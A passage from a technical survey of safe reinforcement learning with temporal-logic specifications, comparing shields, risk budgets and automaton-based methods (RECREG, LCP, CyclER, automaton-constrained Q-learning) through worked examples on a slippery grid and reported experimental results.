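Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, try to connect such learned shields to a limit on risk over the whole run. Their method handles regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. These include all LTL safety formulas. The agent learns a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever violating the property. The shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a budget for the current step. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The agent also records a value of 0 for each rejected action, so that it learns to stop proposing such actions.

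The step budgets must add up to no more than the total risk limit. With a limit of 0.2 and six moves on the example grid, equal budgets would be 0.033 each. The shield would therefore block both slippery moves, which each have a risk of 0.1, although the short route's total risk of 0.19 is within the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a less restrictive rule, which subtracts only the current move's risk from the remaining budget and divides the result by the probability of surviving that move. The first slippery move then leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.111, which is enough to allow the second.

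Their safety theorem requires the backup policy's risk at the start to be below the limit, and the step budgets to total at most the limit. These conditions are slightly too weak. Suppose the limit is 0.1, a forced first move fails with probability 0.09, and an optional second move fails with probability 0.04. With a budget of 0.05 for each step, the shield allows the optional move, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 = 0.126. The limit holds if the starting risk and the step budgets together stay within it. On the original grid, the starting risk is 0, so the difference doesn't matter.

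If the designer gives RECREG the transition probabilities, its guarantee holds from the first episode. Otherwise, the agent can estimate the probabilities from its own experience or learn the risk of each action without a model. Both alternatives assume that if an action is too risky, the danger shows up within a known number of steps.

When the agent estimates the probabilities, the guarantee starts only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits is proportional to

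(H/ε′)² |S| ln(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show up, ε′ is a tolerance below the step budget, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid with a limit of 0.1, six equal budgets, four actions and 99 percent confidence, this is about 9.5 million visits for each state and action, if we set the hidden constant to 1. By then, the agent would have fallen into the lava about a million times from S alone. The version without a model has a guarantee only in the limit.

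In tests on small environments, RECREG's measured safety nearly always met the requirement, while other learners were less reliable or earned less reward. These measurements are averaged over ten runs and cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they exclude any accidents from earlier in training, when the agent was still learning its model.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with the risk-budget shield when both had access to the true probabilities. Each cell gives the return and the measured probability of staying safe.

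| Environment | Required safety | RECREG | Risk-budget shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.933 / 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

Each method fell slightly short of the requirement once, but within the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, even though the risk-budget shield allows the best policy within the limit and step budgets may exclude it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to learning, because a good policy is harder to find when the agent must choose allowances as well as actions.

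For larger problems, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3 and tested on the Atari game Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which requires an automaton with 31 states. Over five runs, the agent scored higher than both the same researchers' 2023 method and a learner with an adjustable penalty, and it rarely broke the rules. The proofs cover this version only if the world model is accurate enough, so the evidence for its safety in Seaquest is the measured violation rate.

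## Learning a task formula under a safety limit

The shields in the previous sections limit an agent's risk while it maximises an ordinary reward. Often the agent also has a task formula to satisfy, and every move costs time or energy. The designer must then decide which of these aims comes first. On the example grid, the task is "(not lava) until goal", the cost is the number of moves until the agent reaches G or the lava, and the risk limit is 0.1. There are at least three sensible orders of priority:

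- **Task first:** find the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, and choose the cheapest of them.
- **Cost first:** choose the cheapest policy that satisfies the formula with at least a given probability, here 0.9.
- **Safety first:** among the policies within the risk limit, choose the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

The table gives the answers for the original grid and for the grid with a second wall above G, which closes the long route.

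| Priority | Grid | Best policy | Satisfaction probability | Probability of lava | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task first | original | long route | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Cost first | original | short route with probability 0.526, otherwise long route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.84 |
| Safety first | original | any policy certain to reach G | 1 | 0 | 6 or more |
| Task first | second wall | short route | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
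| Cost first | second wall | none | | | |
| Safety first | second wall | short route with probability 0.526, otherwise stay off the slippery floor | 0.426 | 0.1 | no limit |

On the original grid, putting the task first rules out any use of the short route, however many moves it would save. Putting safety first also leads to G with certainty, but it doesn't penalize delay, so an agent that moves back and forth next to S a thousand times before setting off rates just as well. With the second wall, an agent that puts the task first crosses the slippery floor in every run, at almost twice the permitted risk, because no policy completes the task with probability above 0.81. An agent that puts safety first completes the task less than half the time.

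If the transition probabilities are known, the linear program for constrained MDPs solves the last two problems, because a satisfaction probability is the expected total of a reward given once. Putting the task first means solving the cost-first problem with the required probability set to the highest achievable value. This makes the solution sensitive to errors in estimating that value. If a learner on the original grid estimates it as 0.99 instead of 1, it can take the short route in 5 percent of runs.

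### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, prioritize completing the task over reducing cost and give a PAC guarantee for any LTL formula. They count the cost only over runs that satisfy the formula, because otherwise a policy could lower its average cost by failing quickly. For example, the short route's average of 1.9 moves is below 2 only because some runs end in lava after one move.

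The cost has two parts. The first is the transient cost, which adds up until the run enters the part of the product MDP where it will stay. The second is the average cost per move after that, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

The algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), needs a simulator that can try any action from any state. It also needs a lower bound β on the nonzero transition probabilities, which is how it avoids the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues. It works in four steps:

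1. Try every action in every product state often enough to see all possible transitions, which takes roughly 1/β samples each. Then find the accepting end components.
2. In each accepting component, collect more samples and find the policy with the lowest average cost. Add a small chance of taking a random permitted action, so that the agent keeps visiting the accepting states.
3. Find the cheapest way to reach these components, with a large cost for never reaching one.
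4. Join the policies from the second and third steps.

The large cost in the third step must outweigh any savings from a less reliable route. If ending in lava costs C, the short route costs 1.9 + 0.19C on average, so the agent chooses the long route only if C is above 21.6. If the agent slipped once in a thousand moves, C would have to be above 2,000. Voloshin and colleagues show how to calculate a sufficient value, but say that any large value is enough in practice.

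The random actions in the second step guarantee that the agent satisfies the formula, but it may do so very slowly. Suppose the agent has to patrol between S and the top right cell, and moves between S and the cell above it cost 1 while all others cost 2. The agent gets the lowest average cost by moving back and forth between S and the cell above it. If it picks a random permitted action 1 percent of the time, it still completes infinitely many rounds, but it takes about 16 million moves on average to reach the top right cell. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that a loop may take exponentially long, and suggest adding time limits to the formula or adjusting the costs. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising the cost per round.

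With a chosen confidence, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within ε_φ of the highest possible, and its cost is within ε_V of the best. The number of samples for each state and action includes a term proportional to

|S|² V̄⁴ / (ε_V² c_min² ε_φ⁴),

where |S| is the number of product states, V̄ is an upper bound on the cost of a good policy and c_min is the lowest cost of a move. On the original grid, with V̄ = 6, an error of one move and ε_φ = 0.05, this is about 17 billion if we set the hidden factors to 1. Halving ε_φ multiplies it by 16.

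In a Pac-Man task, where the agent had to collect food and keep avoiding a ghost, the algorithm found a good policy after about 11 samples for each state and action, far fewer than the 350 or so that the theory requires just to find the accepting components. The satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than with Hasanbeig and colleagues' automaton-based rewards, with or without extra hints. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the learner with hints also did fairly well.

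The guarantee covers only the policy that LCP returns, so nothing limits the risk while the algorithm collects samples.

### Rewarding partial progress

LCP stores estimates for a finite list of states. For robots with continuous positions and movements, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, train a neural network to maximise

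ordinary return + λ × automaton return.

The automaton return discounts rewards by the number of accepting visits so far, not by the time between them. With a discount of 0.9 per visit, reaching G is worth 9 no matter how long it takes, so the automaton return is 9 for the long route and 7.29 for the short one.

Shah and colleagues also put the task first, so λ must be large enough that no ordinary reward can compensate for a lower automaton return. They prove that a sufficient λ exists if there is a gap between the best automaton return and the next best. On the grid, this gap is 1.71 for policies that don't randomise. If randomising is allowed, there is no gap, because an agent that takes the short route once in a million runs is almost as reliable as one that never takes it. The paper describes the gap as sufficient but not necessary, and the grid is an example. If every move has a reward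 of −1, with a discount factor of 0.9, the long route has the highest combined score whenever λ is above 1.68. If the agent slipped only once in a thousand moves, λ would have to be above about 155.

The designer usually doesn't know the gap, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. As with fixed penalties in constrained MDPs, no value of λ solves the cost-first problem, because the satisfaction probability on the grid jumps from 0.81 to 1 as λ passes 1.68.

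A second difficulty is that the agent may never complete the task by chance, and so never receive any automaton reward. Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, rewards partial progress. Before training, a program lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and the cycles that lead from one accepting visit to the next. After each run, it checks how far the agent got along each. Each transition on a path of n transitions earns a reward of 1/n, but only once between accepting visits. The agent receives the rewards for the path on which it got furthest.

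In the original key task, the only path is to pick up the key and then bring it to S. An agent that picks up the key and then falls into the lava earns 1/2 instead of 0. When there are several paths, the program doesn't need to be given the physically possible ones in advance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region, and one path through the automaton requires it to be in all three at once. An agent that visits red and then green earns 0 for that path and 2/3 for the path that visits the regions one by one, so the program uses the second path. CyclER can also reward the agent for getting closer to the next region.

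The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run and, after the slash, the ordinary reward. In FlatWorld, a point moves among coloured regions. In the other two environments, simulated robots visit zones or press buttons.

| Training | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| Automaton reward only on acceptance | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
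| The same, without ordinary reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |

Without rewards for partial progress, the agent collected the ordinary reward and ignored the task. In FlatWorld, the weight λ also had to pass a threshold before the agent made any accepting visits. It made none with λ at 100 or 200, and about two per run at 300 or 400. Its ordinary reward fell from 69.6 to 37.2 when λ rose from 200 to 300.

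These visits show that the agent completed rounds, but they don't measure the probability of satisfying the formula, because a run with two accepting visits may still enter a forbidden region later. The theorems prove that a policy with the highest combined return satisfies the formula with nearly the highest probability. They don't guarantee that a neural network will find such a policy, and the second row of the table shows how badly it can fail. The method also has no safety limit during training.

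### Safety conditions that change with the task

An automaton can also determine the cost in a constrained MDP. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) write each constraint as a pattern of forbidden behaviour, such as moving left, right, left and right in a row. An automaton tracks the agent's progress through the pattern, and the agent incurs a cost when it completes the pattern. The agent also observes the automaton's state, so it can tell how close it is to a violation. With this information, a learner with an adjustable penalty accumulated less cost over training in 11 of 12 simulated robot tasks, although its final reward was sometimes lower.

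Quint and colleagues also test a stricter version that looks one step ahead in the automaton and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pattern. This prevents every violation if the agent's own actions determine the pattern and a permitted action always exists. The check wouldn't help on the slippery floor, where the same action may or may not end in lava. In the Atari game Seaquest, they tested a rule against moving too long in one direction. When they removed the check after training, the agent broke the rule 8.3 times per 100 steps, close to the 9.7 of an agent trained without constraints.

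In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025), Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi combine a task with a safety condition that can change as the task progresses. For each automaton state, a program finds the labels that would make the task impossible and forbids them in that state. In the original key task, the agent must avoid lava until it delivers the key. After that, the formula permits lava, so the safety condition no longer applies.

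For each action, the agent learns to estimate the usual discounted return for completing the task and Q_c, the expected lowest value of the safety signal from then on. It chooses the action with the highest estimated return among those whose Q_c is above a threshold L.

Suppose the signal is 1 outside the lava and −1 in it. Then Q_c is 1 minus twice the risk, so it is 0.62 for the short route. Manganaris and colleagues recommend L = 0 for every task. On the grid, this allows any risk below 0.5, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent takes the short route. To keep the risk below 0.1, the designer would have to set L to 0.8. Manganaris and colleagues also state that the final policy never violates the safety condition if that is possible, but a threshold of 0 doesn't guarantee this on a slippery floor.

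The lowest signal is easier to learn than a sum of costs because the agent only has to predict whether a violation will happen, not how long it will last. To learn the task faster, the agent also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the agent reached by accident as the goal. This works because each automaton state has a list of places to reach next.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the correct values if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds. The experiments use neural networks and continuous states, which the proof doesn't cover. The agent also explores by taking random actions without checking their safety, so the limit wouldn't hold during training even with a finite table. The method handles only formulas that deterministic Büchi automata can express, so it can't handle "eventually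 always not start".

The table gives success rates in percent for a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, in that order. One rival method learns a separate skill for each goal and applies a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. The other uses a reward machine and ends the run after a violation.

| Task | Automaton constrained Q-learning | Separate skills | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
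| Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 4 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 98 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Keep visiting two goals, always avoid a region | 63 / 83 / 78 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Each figure averages five training runs. The 60 percent success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8, which is consistent with three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed. For the endless task, a success means one complete round without a violation.

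Both additions improved the success rate. Without hindsight replay, the average over all tasks except the endless one fell from 91.5 to 12.9 percent. On the two remaining tasks with a safety condition, the success rate fell from 75.4 to 4.6 percent when the agent used a discounted sum of costs instead of the lowest signal. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm working inside a cabinet and ran it on the real arm. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated tests, but a policy that fails 10 percent of the time could plausibly do the same.

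### A safety check on nearby states

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, combine their automaton-based rewards with a safety check during learning. The agent can see the labels of nearby states. It starts with a belief about where its moves lead, which may be wrong, and updates it after every move. Before each action, the agent calculates the risk of reaching an unsafe state in the near future, and the check blocks the action if this risk is at least p_critical, a threshold the designer chooses.

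Let u_H(x) be 1 if state x is safe and 0 if it isn't. The agent works backwards from a horizon of H steps:

u_k(x) = min_a Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) u_{k+1}(x′).

The estimated risk of action a in state s is then 1 − Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) u₀(s′). Taking the minimum assumes the most dangerous behaviour after the current move, whereas Jansen and colleagues' shield assumes the safest. At first, the agent looks as far ahead as it can see and may take only the least risky action. As it visits a state more often, the horizon shrinks to one step and the agent may take riskier actions, up to the threshold.

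With H = 1 and the correct slip probability, going right from S has an estimated risk of 0.19. Going down from the cell above S can't end in lava, but its estimated risk is 0.1 because the agent might go right next. If p_critical is 0.1, the check blocks this move and, for the same reason, the move left into S. So the agent can never bring the key from the top right cell back to S, although the long way there and back has no risk.

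Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that learning still converges, because Q-learning can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one. But the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the agent never tries the blocked ones. The proof therefore covers the best policy only if that policy doesn't need a blocked action. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that p_critical can change the final policy when safety conflicts with the task.

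How well the check works also depends on the agent's initial belief. In the paper's slippery grid, the agent at first believes that every move takes it to the intended cell, although 15 percent of moves end in a random neighbouring cell. On the example grid, an agent with this belief would calculate a risk of 0 for going right from S, so the check couldn't warn it before its first fall.

The slippery grid had a narrow bridge between unsafe cells. The agent entered no unsafe cell in 500 training episodes with the check, but 36.5 percent of episodes ended in one without it. The threshold was 0.82, so the check allowed very risky actions. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose this value for illustration and recommend a cautious one for unknown environments.

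In a Pac-Man game with four ghosts, the check reduced the share of failed training episodes from 52.7 to 10.8 percent, which still left more than 2,000 failures in 20,000 episodes. The paper's figures for the agent without the check are inconsistent. It reports that this agent won 47 percent of the 20,000 episodes, but also that its first win took 80,000 episodes.

### Keeping a risk limit while learning the task

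On the grid with the second wall, a local check can't produce the best policy for a designer who puts safety first. With p_critical at 0.1, the check blocks the move right from S, and the agent never reaches G, as with a classical shield. At 0.2, the check allows both slippery moves in every run, and the risk is 0.19. The best policy takes the short route in 52.6 percent of runs.

The risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows exactly this policy if the designer knows the slip probability. Its safety theorem doesn't depend on the reward, so the designer can combine the shield with an automaton-based reward and keep the limit of 0.1 throughout training. The theorem still holds when a neural network chooses the actions and allowances, provided the shield checks every choice.

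The guarantees for learning the task are more fragile. The convergence proofs for tabular learning don't cover the infinitely many possible allowances. Even an agent that learns the optimal policy for a discounted reward can fail to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. On the original grid, with a reward of 1 at G and a discount factor of 0.9, the shielded agent learns to use its whole risk budget. It satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, although the long route would satisfy it with probability 1 and use none of the budget.
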